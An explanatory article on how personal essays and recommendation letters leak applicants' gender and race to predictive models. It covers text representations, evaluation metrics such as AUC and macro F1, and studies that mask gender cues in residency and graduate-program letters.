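# How personal essays and recommendation letters reveal gender and race to predictive models

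## Application texts and how a model reads them

Selective universities in the United States, and many employers, judge applicants partly on what they write about themselves and what teachers or supervisors write about them. An institution that uses a statistical model to sort or score applications can withhold each applicant's gender and race from the model, but these texts often reveal them. A recommender may call the applicant "she", and an applicant may describe growing up as a Latina or playing softball for six years. Computer scientists and education researchers study how much of this information a model can recover and how the model uses it.

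### Essays, supplements and letters

An application file at a selective university usually contains a personal essay and recommendation letters from teachers, and sometimes one or more supplements. Applicants most often write the personal essay in response to one of seven prompts on the Common Application, an online form that many US universities share. They write each supplement in response to a question set by a single university.

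*Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) describes a selective university that required a personal essay, two supplements and two letters in 2022–23. Applicants chose between two prompts for one of the supplements, and one prompt invited them to discuss their identity. So some of the information about race in these files is there because the university asked for it. Other universities require fewer essays. Georgia Tech dropped its supplemental essay in August 2026 to simplify its application, following the University of Georgia, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026).

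English has no gendered word for "I", so an applicant can write a 600-word essay without stating their gender, but someone writing a recommendation letter can hardly avoid "he" or "she". Words that directly indicate gender or race, such as "she", "Mr." or "Latina", are explicit cues. Implicit cues, such as "softball", don't directly indicate either but are more common in texts by or about one group.

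### Why admissions offices ask for prose

These requirements come from holistic review, in which colleges consider an applicant's whole file, including essays and letters, and not only grades and test scores. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of college applicants, quotes the College Board, which runs the SAT, describing holistic review as weighing "multiple, intersecting factors—academic, nonacademic, and contextual". Essays are supposed to show how well an applicant writes and let a reader judge the applicant as a person.

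According to the historians' account summarized in *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020), admissions officers at elite private universities added essays and other qualitative material in the early twentieth century so that they could keep favoring the Protestant families they were used to, after test scores had begun to favor Jewish applicants. Over the following decades the justification nearly reversed, and the same material came to be seen as a safeguard against the bias of any single number. Many universities also weighed race directly until the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

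Reading whole application files takes a lot of work. When Alvero and colleagues wrote, Stanford was choosing about 2,000 students from more than 47,000 applications, and four University of California campuses each evaluated over 90,000. At that volume, a model that ranks files or prepares them for a human reader is obviously appealing.

### Protected attributes and proxies

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's data-science course MSE 125, defines a protected attribute as one on which it is illegal to discriminate when making a decision. In the United States, various statutes protect race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability. Each is typically a column in a dataset, and the simplest precaution is to delete that column. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness.

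Removing a protected attribute from a model's input fails to hide it because of proxies, which are other features that carry information about it. A proxy can be a single item, such as the first name on a résumé, or a combination of items, such as a person's browsing history (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). A home address can also be a proxy for ethnicity when a résumé omits it (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey).

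Combinations matter most for text, because a text contains thousands of weak clues. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female. One such fact reveals little about anyone, but many together support a good guess. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, and the group averages lie a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With one such feature, a classifier can pick the right group 52% of the time. With a hundred independent features, it can do so 69% of the time, and with a thousand, 94%. Words in an essay are not independent ("softball" and "pitcher" tend to appear together), so accuracy rises more slowly with real text.

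The Stanford chapter demonstrates the failure with a simulation of 5,000 people. Each person has a group, an ability score and a proxy that rises with both, and the outcome depends on ability and, modestly, on group. A model given all three inputs predicted success rates that differed by 0.105 between the two groups. A model given only the proxy predicted a larger gap of 0.147, but it had lost the ability score as well as the group column. Given how the simulation generates its data, a model that lost only the group column would show a gap of roughly 0.04. Deleting the column would then remove a good part of the difference, and the model would recover the rest through the proxy.

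The same pattern appears in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports experiments on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender and race removed. One version also removed the features most strongly correlated with them. Classifiers could still predict the sensitive information from the remaining features. Removing the correlated features made the income predictions worse, and removing gender and race did not make them fairer.

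### Four ways to turn a text into model input

A model computes with numbers, so someone must first convert the letter or essay into them. The conversion determines which signals reach the model.

The oldest method in common use is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It counts how often each word occurs in a text and multiplies the count by a weight, the natural logarithm of the number of texts in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Take 100 letters. If "she" occurs in 48 of them, each use weighs ln(100/48) = 0.73. If "softball" occurs in two, each use weighs ln(100/2) = 3.9. A letter with twelve uses of "she" and one of "softball" therefore scores 8.8 on the first word and 3.9 on the second. A word found in all 100 letters weighs ln(1), which is zero, and drops out. (Software packages often add small constants to this formula, which shifts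 the figures a little.)

The weight measures how rare a word is, not how much it reveals about gender. "Softball" weighs five times as much per use as "she", but it can help with only two of the hundred letters, while "she" helps with almost all of them. A classifier corrects for this during training by learning its own coefficient for every word. How the text is prepared can matter more. Lee and colleagues cut words down to their stems and removed everything but letters of the alphabet. Many programmers also delete "stop words", a list of very common words that usually includes "he" and "she". Lee and colleagues don't describe this step, but it removes the plainest gender cue in a recommendation letter before the text reaches the model.

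A topic model describes a text by its themes. The usual algorithm, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a topic as a list of word probabilities and a text as a mixture of topics, and it adjusts both until together they fit the words in the collection well. A researcher then labels each topic by looking at its most probable words. One letter might be 40% laboratory work and 25% athletics, with the rest spread across other topics. Lee and colleagues used 20 topics per document and gave their model these along with the TF-IDF weights. Describing a text with 20 numbers instead of thousands loses a lot of detail. "Softball" may be absorbed into a general sports topic, although that topic can still be a proxy for gender or race if one group writes about it more.

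Both methods ignore word order. "She" in a personal essay may well refer to the applicant's mother, and a word count cannot distinguish her from the applicant. An embedding can preserve some of that difference. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural language model produces by processing the text in sequence. Texts with similar content get similar lists. No single number in the list stands for gender, so deleting one column would not remove the information about gender. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Quantifying Holistic Review*, use such embeddings in a college admission model that they tested on synthetic applicants.

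The newest approach, direct prompting, skips the separate conversion. An institution gives a large language model the essay or the whole file, with an instruction such as to score the essay from 1 to 10 or to recommend admission. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* studies language models in this role, and Zeng and Shen have one score the essays in their study. The institution doesn't need to train a model on its past decisions, but it also has no table of word coefficients to inspect. The practical way to learn what affected a score is to change the text and run the prompt again.

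### Measuring how well a model guesses

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It means little without the base rate, the share of a class in the data, because always guessing the most common class gives an accuracy equal to that class's share. In the essays that Alvero and colleagues studied, always guessing the more common gender was right 58% of the time, so a classifier with 60% accuracy would have learned almost nothing. They split family income at the median, so always guessing the same income group was right 50% of the time. The problem gets worse as classes become more unequal. The university in the study by Lee and colleagues admitted 4.9% of its regular-round applicants, so a model that rejected all of them would match the university's decisions 95.1% of the time.

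Macro F1 is one remedy. It averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving each class equal weight regardless of size. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the model's labels for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds.

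In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are underrepresented minorities (URM), a label that in US studies usually covers Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. One classifier labels nobody as URM. Another correctly labels 12 of the 20 and wrongly labels 12 of the other 80 as URM.

| | Labels nobody URM | Finds 12 of 20, with 12 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
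| F1 for URM applicants | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1 for other applicants | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.725 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the two. Zeng and Shen's results show a milder form of the same effect. They report accuracy above 75% and an F1 of 0.74 when classes are weighted by size, but a macro F1, which weights all classes equally, of 0.69, so their model did worse on the smaller classes.

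The last row of the table gives the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and it does not change just because one class is rarer. However, it does not show how often the model's labels are wrong, and half of the people labeled URM by the better classifier in the table, which has an AUC of 0.725, are not URM.

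For a single yes/no cue the AUC follows from two percentages. Draw one text at random from group A and one from group B, and rank the text with the cue higher. Let a be the share of group A's texts that contain the cue and b the share of group B's. The text from A wins outright with probability a(1 − b). The two tie, because both have the cue or neither has, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and a tie counts half. The terms in ab cancel, which leaves:

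AUC = 0.5 + (rate in group A − rate in group B) / 2

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the equivalent result in medical terms, that the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In his example, a positive sign appears in 50 of 85 cases (59%) and 32 of 84 non-cases (38%), which gives an AUC of 0.604. Without half-credit for ties, the same table gives 0.364, and Muschelli found one command in the statistics package Stata that reports this lower figure.

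The formula is a useful check on lists of words that one group uses far more often than another. If "she" occurs in 95% of letters about women and, because writers mention other people too, in 10% of letters about men, that word alone gives an AUC of 0.925. Women in the study by Alvero and colleagues used "softball" 41.5 times as often as men did. If 4% of women's essays and 0.1% of men's contained it, a ratio of 40, the AUC would be only 0.52, because so few essays contain the word, even though it is nearly conclusive in those that do.

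### Presence, decoding and use

Researchers can test whether application texts contain a signal of gender or race by comparing how often a word or theme occurs in letters about women and in letters about men, or in essays by applicants of different races.

Whether a model can decode the signal also depends on the type of model and the form in which it receives the text. For example, a word-count model cannot use pronouns, even if every letter contains them, when its programmer has removed stop words. The standard test is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the text, then measure its performance on texts it was not trained on. Ceccon and colleagues use the AUC of such a classifier to measure the strength of the proxies in a dataset. If the classifier fails, that is only weak evidence that the signal is absent, since a better classifier or a richer representation of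 the text might succeed.

A model uses a signal of gender or race if changing only that signal would change the applicant's score. To test explicit cues, a researcher can simply replace "she" with "he" throughout a letter, adjust the name, and compare the scores. Implicit cues are harder to test this way because replacing "softball" with "chess" changes what the applicant did as well as what a reader might infer about gender.

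A model may be able to decode gender without using it to make predictions. Training gives weight to a signal only where it helps predict the target, so whether a model uses gender depends largely on the past decisions or ratings it learns to reproduce. If those varied with gender, Barocas and his coauthors expect a model without the gender column to use other features as a substitute. Unequal results alone do not show that a model uses gender, because women and men in an applicant pool may also differ in grades or intended major. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) draw this distinction with two terms from employment law. Impact disparity means that outcomes differ between groups, and treatment disparity means that the rule itself treats the groups differently. They show that trying to equalize outcomes with a model blind to group membership can indirectly reintroduce treatment disparity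 through features that correlate with the group.

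## Gender in recommendation letters, with and without pronouns

### How often a letter states gender

A recommender writes about the applicant in the third person, so the applicant's gender comes up in almost every sentence. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write 30 pairs of letters for imaginary applicants to orthopedic surgery residencies. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the applicant was "Hannah" and "she" or "Eric" and "he". Directly gendered words such as "her" and "his" made up about 6% of the text, or 18 to 20 words in a letter of roughly 300, and no letter contained a word of the other gender.

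Letters by human writers are messier because they also mention patients, colleagues and families. Most of the explicit gender cues are pronouns. Nouns such as "gentleman", "lady" and "wife" are much rarer. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (Rana, Malerba and Shanker, 2026) reports average frequencies of well under 1% for these nouns in 431 letters for neurology applicants.

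*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anesthesiology residency program. Based on the applicants' self-reported gender, 6,205 letters (69%) were about men and 2,787 (31%) were about women. The researchers replaced the applicants' names with placeholders, left the rest of the text unchanged, including pronouns, and trained a small language model called DistilBERT to label each letter "male" or "female". The model correctly labeled 99.9% of the letters held out of training, so removing names alone did almost nothing to hide gender from it.

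### Making every letter read as if it were about a woman

Alexander (2022), in *Text Mining for Bias*, removed explicit gender language, including pronouns, from more than 3,000 anesthesiology letters and found that an algorithm could still predict gender better than chance. The 2026 study repeats the test with more letters and newer models.

Alexander and colleagues merged two published lists of gendered words, which include pronouns, titles and words like "father", "actor" and "fraternity". They wrote search patterns that also caught plurals, contractions and words next to punctuation, and changed every male word to its female counterpart. "He" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority", so that every letter seemed to be about a woman. They considered neutral words such as "they", but worried that these would make the letters ungrammatical and awkward.

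Replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones can itself reveal gender. "His" corresponds to both "her" and "hers", so a word-for-word replacement may turn "a strength of his" into "a strength of her", an error that would appear only in letters about men. A classifier could learn from such errors, though the results suggest they provided little information.

The researchers trained three models on the altered letters, using 80% of them for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained model from the same family, and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters. DistilBERT was the most accurate, at 63.3%, followed by Llama 2 at 61.2% and RoBERTa at 61.0%.

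### Is 63% better than chance?

Alexander and colleagues call this accuracy "well above chance". It is better than a coin flip, but 69% of the letters are about men, so all three models did worse than always answering "male" would. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, "up to 68%", which doesn't match the detailed results and is still below 69%.

The models may still have learned something. DistilBERT identified some women, though it also mislabeled some men. Macro recall, the average of the recall for women and the recall for men, is a fairer measure here. Any guessing method unrelated to gender scores 0.5 on average, including always answering "male", which gets all the men right and none of the women. DistilBERT scored 0.573, correctly labeling 40% of the women's letters and 74% of the men's.

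In 1,000 letters with the same mix, 310 would be about women. At these rates, DistilBERT would label about 304 letters "female", and 125 of those labels would be correct. If 304 letters were picked at random, 94 would be about women. The model therefore correctly identifies roughly 30 more letters about women than random selection would, but most of its "female" labels are wrong.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The test set held about 900 letters, so the standard error of macro recall is roughly 0.017, which puts 0.573 about four standard errors above 0.5. A bigger concern is that the model may have partly relied on details that identify applicants. Residency applicants usually send several letters. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, for example, covers 1,707 letters for 553 people. Alexander and colleagues divided their letters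 at random and don't mention keeping each applicant's letters together. If one letter about a woman's unusual research project was in the training set and another was in the test set, DistilBERT could have used the project to get her gender right. The wording itself may therefore reveal less about gender than 0.573 suggests.

### Finding the leftover cues

To see what the models had learned, the researchers used TF-IDF to find words that were more common in letters for one gender, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find words that influenced a trained model's predictions.

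SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one letter and its average output, and divides that difference among the letter's words. A word's effect depends on which other words are present. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of "male" to a letter with neither "military" nor "combat" in it, 66% with "military" alone, 70% with "combat" alone, and 72% with both. "Military" adds 6 points if it is added first and 2 if "combat" is already there. SHAP averages the two, which gives "military" 4 points. "Combat" adds 10 or 6, so it gets 8. The two shares add up to the full 12-point difference.

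With n words, the same average runs over every subset S of the other words:

SHAP value of word i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here f is the model's output and |S| is the number of words in the subset. The factorials give the share of all word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A letter has too many subsets to try them all, so software estimates the sum. Alexander and colleagues averaged each word's value across letters and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. For Llama 2, they used only 100 letters to save computing time.

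For TF-IDF, they joined all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another. Nearly any ordinary word occurs in both documents, so all such words get the same rarity weight, and the comparison depends on how often each word is used.

| | Letters about women | Letters about men |
|---|---|---|
| More common adjectives (TF-IDF) | outstanding, pediatric, public, global, compassionate | calm, young, good, respectful, humble |
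| More common nouns (TF-IDF) | health, research, education, community, leadership | medicine, staff, knowledge, physician, practice |
| More common verbs (TF-IDF) | take, complete, support, organize, present | show, like, feel, believe, learn |
| Words that moved predictions (SHAP) | humanitarian, delightful, wonderful, children | respectful, military, combat, humble |

Some of these are words of praise, which social scientists have studied for decades. Others describe what the applicant did. "Military" and "combat" presumably come from letters about veterans, and "pediatric" from letters about work with children. One item near the top of the women's list is a fragment of the placeholder the researchers put in for names, not a word the recommenders wrote.

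The differences are small. "Global" scored only about twice as high for women as for men, and that was the largest ratio on the TF-IDF lists. "Research" scored 0.122 for women and 0.108 for men. No word on the lists comes close to identifying an individual applicant's gender, but the lists rank words by absolute difference, so they would leave out a rare word that strongly indicates gender, as "softball" does in the admission essays.

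The two methods also disagree about some words. In a follow-up test, the researchers took letters that DistilBERT had labeled correctly at first but mislabeled once the leftover cues were masked. They hid one word at a time and counted how often the label changed. Hiding "leadership" changed the label from "male" to "female" about 9 times and the other way 3 times, so the word had been pushing DistilBERT toward "male". Yet "leadership" is slightly more common in the letters about women. "Research" and "support" show the same reversal. "Rotation", a period of training in one hospital department, is slightly more common in letters about men but pushed the model toward "female".

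This is possible because DistilBERT uses words in combination. "Leadership" might affect the prediction differently beside "military" than beside "community". The counts are also small, and they come only from letters whose label had changed for the worse. Either kind of word list is therefore a poor guide to how a model would classify a given letter.

### Masking the leftover cues

In the last stage, Alexander and colleagues took each method's top ten adjectives, nouns and verbs for each gender, replaced them with a placeholder in the altered letters, and trained the models again. They made one set of letters without the SHAP words and another without the TF-IDF words. DistilBERT and RoBERTa have a built-in symbol for a hidden word, but Llama 2 doesn't, so the researchers used its symbol for an unknown word.

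| | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "male" | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| DistilBERT, all gendered words female | 0.633 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| DistilBERT, SHAP words also masked | 0.597 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| DistilBERT, TF-IDF words also masked | 0.610 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| RoBERTa, all gendered words female | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa, SHAP words also masked | 0.585 | 0.570 | 0.550 |
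| RoBERTa, TF-IDF words also masked | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.530 |
| Llama 2, all gendered words female | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| Llama 2, SHAP words also masked | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2, TF-IDF words also masked | 0.685 | 0.497 | 0.407 |

Alexander and colleagues take the falls in macro F1 across the three models as evidence that the models "relied heavily" on the masked words. Llama 2's fall was the largest, at about 15 points, but its scores after SHAP masking are exactly those of a program that always answers "male", and its scores after TF-IDF masking are almost the same. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%. Most likely, Llama 2 failed to learn the task from letters full of unknown-word symbols and defaulted to the more common answer. Its fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence of how much of the gender signal was in the masked words.

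The results for DistilBERT and RoBERTa are more informative. Masking dozens of their most influential words lowered DistilBERT's macro recall by about a point at most, less than the standard error of a single test. RoBERTa's macro recall rose by two points when the SHAP words were masked. Either the models used other words instead, or the masked words individually mattered little. Both explanations are consistent with a gender signal spread thinly over a large vocabulary.

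In another experiment, the researchers sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics, recorded only which topics each letter touched on, and trained a simple classifier on those records. Its macro recall was 0.56, nearly as good as DistilBERT's. Adding DistilBERT's representation of the text raised it only to 0.58. Much of the weak gender signal therefore lies in what the letters are about, and masking individual words can't remove that part without removing the content. The researchers point out that masking already leaves incomplete sentences that a human reader may struggle to follow.

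### Other recent studies of letters alone

Two other studies from 2026 found even less. *Evaluation of Gender Bias in Psychiatry Residency Letters of Recommendation* (Raml, Kerlek and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 975 letters for men and 764 for women with software that counts words in 96 themes. Only the counts of words referring directly to males or females differed significantly. The study also tried to predict gender with LASSO, a form of regression that gives zero weight to features that don't improve predictions enough. LASSO identified no theme that helped tell women's letters from men's.

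Rana and colleagues compared neurology letters on 16 measures, including words about ability, warmth and hard work, but didn't train a classifier. They found no significant difference between letters for women and letters for men in their main analysis. When they divided the letters by the recommender's academic rank, one difference held up: full professors used nouns like "gentleman" for men more often than they used the equivalent nouns for women.

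These null results are compatible with the anesthesiology study. Counting words by theme discards most of a letter's detail, and both samples were much smaller. Comparing 96 averages across 1,739 letters could easily miss a signal that gives DistilBERT a macro recall of 0.573 after training on about 7,200. Specialties may also differ. Still, the null results make it hard to argue that recommenders in medicine reveal an applicant's gender through their choice of praise. Without explicit cues, a model can predict gender from a single residency letter only slightly better than chance.

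### Whole application files

The results are very different when a model gets the whole application file. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 cycle to a large master's program in public policy. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, three recommendation letters and several short essays. They converted each type of document into an embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, kept the first 250 numbers for each type, and trained a linear model to predict the applicant's self-reported gender.

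The AUC was 99.6% with the original text. Isley and colleagues also made a male and a female version of every file, changing only the name, pronouns and other explicit cues. Switching from the female to the male version raised the model's estimated probability that the applicant was a man by an average of 91 percentage points. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the explicit cues, as it does with letters.

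They then produced a neutral version. A language model went through each document and marked the applicant's name and every explicit sign of their gender, including titles, kinship words, occupations like "waitress", and membership in fraternities, sororities or single-sex schools. A second model looked for anything the first had missed, and the researchers reviewed the cases that the models couldn't resolve. A program then replaced the marked words with neutral terms, such as "they" for "she". (The transcripts, as converted for the study, contained neither names nor references to gender.) This is more careful than replacing words from a list, because it takes into account whom each word refers to.

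Even so, the AUC after redaction was still 81.2%.

### Why whole files reveal more

The linear model's AUC of 81.2% and DistilBERT's macro recall of 0.573 aren't directly comparable. If the linear model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for women and men, its AUC corresponds to a macro recall of about 0.73 at the best cut-off. The gap to explain is therefore between about 0.73 and 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5.

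One reason for the gap is the amount of text, since each file has three letters, which give a model more information than one. But if each letter were as informative as an anesthesiology letter and independent of the others, pooling three would raise 57% only to about 63%, and reaching 73% would take ten or more. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes.

The résumé is a good candidate. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025) reports that a neural network could predict gender from job applicants' summaries of their work experience with 80% accuracy, against a base rate of 50%. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers balanced the data so that women and men had similar occupations, degrees and ages. Those differences therefore explain part of the accuracy, but 72% still matches the figure for the redacted master's files. Career differences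 may also help explain why the results for residency letters are weak, since applicants to one anesthesiology program have all been to medical school and want the same job, while applicants to a public policy degree come from many kinds of work.

Isley and colleagues also used a stronger text model, but that seems to matter less. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared nine embedding models on the same task. The classifier used short biographies and some structured data from a synthetic set of 24,000 résumés, with equal numbers of women and men. Accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.5% with the original biographies, and from 74.5% to 80.2% with names, pronouns and titles removed. In the second case, the model that Isley and colleagues used was the most accurate, at 80.2%. RoBERTa got 76.8%, and even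 fastText, an older method that averages one fixed list of numbers per word, got 74.5%.

On identical text, the best embedding beat RoBERTa by about three points. The type of text made a much larger difference. RoBERTa reached 76.8% on these biographies but a macro recall of only 55% on the anesthesiology letters. The comparison is rough, since the biographies are synthetic and the two teams trained their classifiers differently, but it suggests that the letters contained less information about gender.

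Alexander and colleagues also limited each text given to DistilBERT and RoBERTa to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is around 400 words of English. The cardiothoracic surgery letters averaged 498 words, and group averages in the neurology study ran from 458 to 584. If anesthesiology letters are similar in length, the models never received the end of many of them, where recommenders often put their overall judgment. However, the topic classifier covered every sentence and did no better than DistilBERT, so the missing endings probably didn't contain much more information about gender. All three language models are also old, and a current one might do better with the same letters.

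The two teams also left different things in the text. Isley and colleagues deliberately kept interests and professions, such as ballet, nursing and engineering, because these are part of an applicant's record. They also kept signs of other people's gender, so an applicant's essay could still include "my husband", which strongly suggests that she is a woman. Alexander and colleagues changed every "husband" to "wife", whoever it referred to. The 81.2% therefore reflects some cues that a stricter redaction could remove, as well as facts about people's lives that it could remove only by deleting information the program wants. Isley and colleagues report one figure for the whole redacted file, so we don't know how much of it comes from the three letters. Training the same classifier on the redacted letters alone would answer that.

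## How letter writers describe women, men and students of different races

Replacing the names and pronouns in a recommendation letter leaves the rest of its wording unchanged. Since the early 2000s, social scientists have compared the wording of letters for women and men, usually because they suspected that letters put women at a disadvantage. Large studies of race came later, and researchers had to separate the habits of letter writers from differences between applicants and between schools.

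### What researchers count

The simplest measure of a letter is its length. Most studies also count words from prepared lists. Agentic words, such as "confident" and "ambitious", describe someone who acts and leads, while communal words, such as "kind" and "helpful", describe someone who looks after others. Standout words, such as "superb" and "exceptional", place a person above their peers. Grindstone words, such as "diligent" and "hardworking", praise effort, and some readers take them as a hint that the applicant lacks talent. Doubt raisers, such as "she should do fine with some supervision", weaken a recommendation openly or by faint praise.

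Letters also differ in the topics they cover. Alexander and colleagues cite research on written feedback to medical students that found more terms about family and children for women. Newer studies sort every sentence by topic, so they can detect when recommenders write more about sports for one group and more about coursework for another.

### Letters for academic jobs

In *Exploring the Color of Glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) read 312 recommendation letters for faculty hired by a large American medical school in the 1990s. Letters about women averaged 227 words and letters about men 253. At least one doubt raiser appeared in 24% of the women's letters and 12% of the men's. By the formula for a single yes/no cue, predicting gender from this difference alone gives an AUC of only 0.56, because about three-quarters of the women's letters contained no doubt raiser.

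Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) used software to count words in 886 letters for 235 men and 42 women who applied for faculty jobs in chemistry and biochemistry. The letters for men and women were more alike than different, although recommenders used more standout words for men.

Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) analyzed 624 letters for junior faculty jobs in psychology and found that recommenders described women as more communal and less agentic than men. In a second study, candidates described as more communal were rated less hirable. Madera and colleagues (2019) examined 624 letters for eight assistant professor jobs and found that both male and female recommenders used more doubt raisers for women. These are apparently the same letters, so the two papers are not independent evidence. When 305 professors rated letters, some kinds of doubt raiser lowered the ratings of both male and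 female candidates.

Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues (2016) judged the overall tone of 1,224 recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience, written by recommenders in 54 countries. Women were about half as likely as men to get an excellent letter rather than a good one, and the recommender's gender made no clear difference.

*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) used far more letters and better controls. It analyzed 6,366 letters for 2,227 new PhDs in economics and finance who applied to one US research institution, and it accounted for each candidate's field and university. Letters for women and men were equally long and had the same share of standout words, but the share of grindstone words was nearly 10% higher for women. The average letter contains only 2.4 grindstone words, so the gap is about one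 extra word in every four letters.

Even that small gap depends on the word list. Hirtle and Kovner removed "work" and "persist" from their grindstone list because both words are common in labor economics, macroeconomics and econometrics. Women are a larger share of candidates in labor economics than in finance or macroeconomics, so keeping "work" would have counted descriptions of some women's research as praise for their diligence.

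Women were also 8 to 15% less likely than men to have a letter recommending them to a "top" department. Much of this gap arises because female professors, who make such recommendations less often, wrote 22% of the letters for women and 15% of those for men.

### Null and reversed results

Studies of residency letters often find little difference between letters for women and men. Hirtle and Kovner list four studies from 2019 to 2022 that found no gender differences or only minor ones, and the psychiatry and neurology studies from 2026 also found few. Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that letters for women applying to master's programs in data and computer science were longer, more specific and more positive than letters for men. In experimental particle physics, letters for women were either similar to those for men or more positive.

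Sample size explains some of this inconsistency. A study needs about 700 independent letters for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, and more if it tests dozens of word lists. Most of the early studies were smaller. When a small study finds a significant gap, its estimate is probably too high, because a modest estimate would not have been significant. Recommenders may also have changed how they write letters since the 1990s.

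### Race in letters for residencies and doctoral jobs

*Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of race. Powers and colleagues (2020) examined 2,625 letters for an orthopedic residency and found more standout words for White applicants and more grindstone words for applicants of color. In 2,624 letters for radiology applicants, Grimm and colleagues (2020) found that senior and male faculty used agentic terms more for White and Asian applicants than for Black and Latino ones. At a public university in the Southeast, however, teachers used slightly fewer grindstone words about Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants.

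Hirtle and Kovner found that recommendation letters in economics differed more by race than by gender. Compared with letters for White candidates, letters for Asian candidates were about 100 words, or 9%, shorter and 25 to 40% less likely to recommend a "top" department. They also had a smaller share of standout words and a slightly larger share of grindstone words. The researchers combined Black and Hispanic candidates because only 1% of the sample was Black. Letters for this group also had a smaller share of standout words, but were no different in length.

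The results for Asian candidates may reflect citizenship rather than race. Asian candidates were 41% of the sample's graduates from US economics programs, but Asians were only 14% of the US citizens and permanent residents who graduated from such programs, so many of the candidates were probably international students. Hirtle and Kovner had no data on citizenship, so they couldn't tell whether recommenders wrote differently about Asian candidates or about foreign ones.

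### Half a million letters from school counselors

The largest study of counselor letters is by Kim, Park and colleagues, the same team that reviewed the research on race. They circulated an early version, *Inequity and College Applications*, in 2024 and published the study in 2025. They obtained 624,108 letters, one per student, that school counselors uploaded to the Common Application in 2018–19 and 2019–20. All the students lived in or came from the United States and applied to at least one college that admitted 40% of applicants or fewer.

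The researchers built their software on 59,776 of the letters and took their results from the other 564,332. They kept all of a counselor's letters in the same group, so the software could not benefit from having already processed that counselor's stock phrases. They left out letters that counselors typed into a text box, about 10% of the total. Those letters tended to be shorter and came more often from public schools and for low-income students, so the study may slightly underestimate some gaps.

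The researchers classified sentences with BERTopic, which uses a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding and a clustering algorithm to group sentences with similar embeddings. They then read sentences from the clusters and merged the clusters into 25 topics under four headings. The average letter had 24.5 sentences, of which 11.3 concerned personal qualities, 5.6 academics, 4.7 extracurricular activities and 2.3 other matters such as formal statements of support. On average, the algorithm left about half a sentence per letter unassigned.

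Six researchers checked the results by classifying the same 100 sentences themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The algorithm is somewhat less reliable than a human reader, and human readers themselves often disagree. The average kappa was 0.528 between pairs of human readers and 0.516 when the algorithm was added as a seventh rater. Kim and colleagues conclude that the algorithm agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the second average covers 21 pairs, 15 of which contain only people, so the six pairs that include the algorithm must average about 0.49. With only the four broad headings, the same arithmetic gives 0.57 for the algorithm and 0.66 for people. If the algorithm's errors are unrelated to race or sex, they mostly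 make real gaps look smaller.

### Gaps before and after controls

Kim and colleagues compared groups five times, each time with stricter controls. They report the figures from all five comparisons for first-generation students, those whose parents had not completed a four-year degree.

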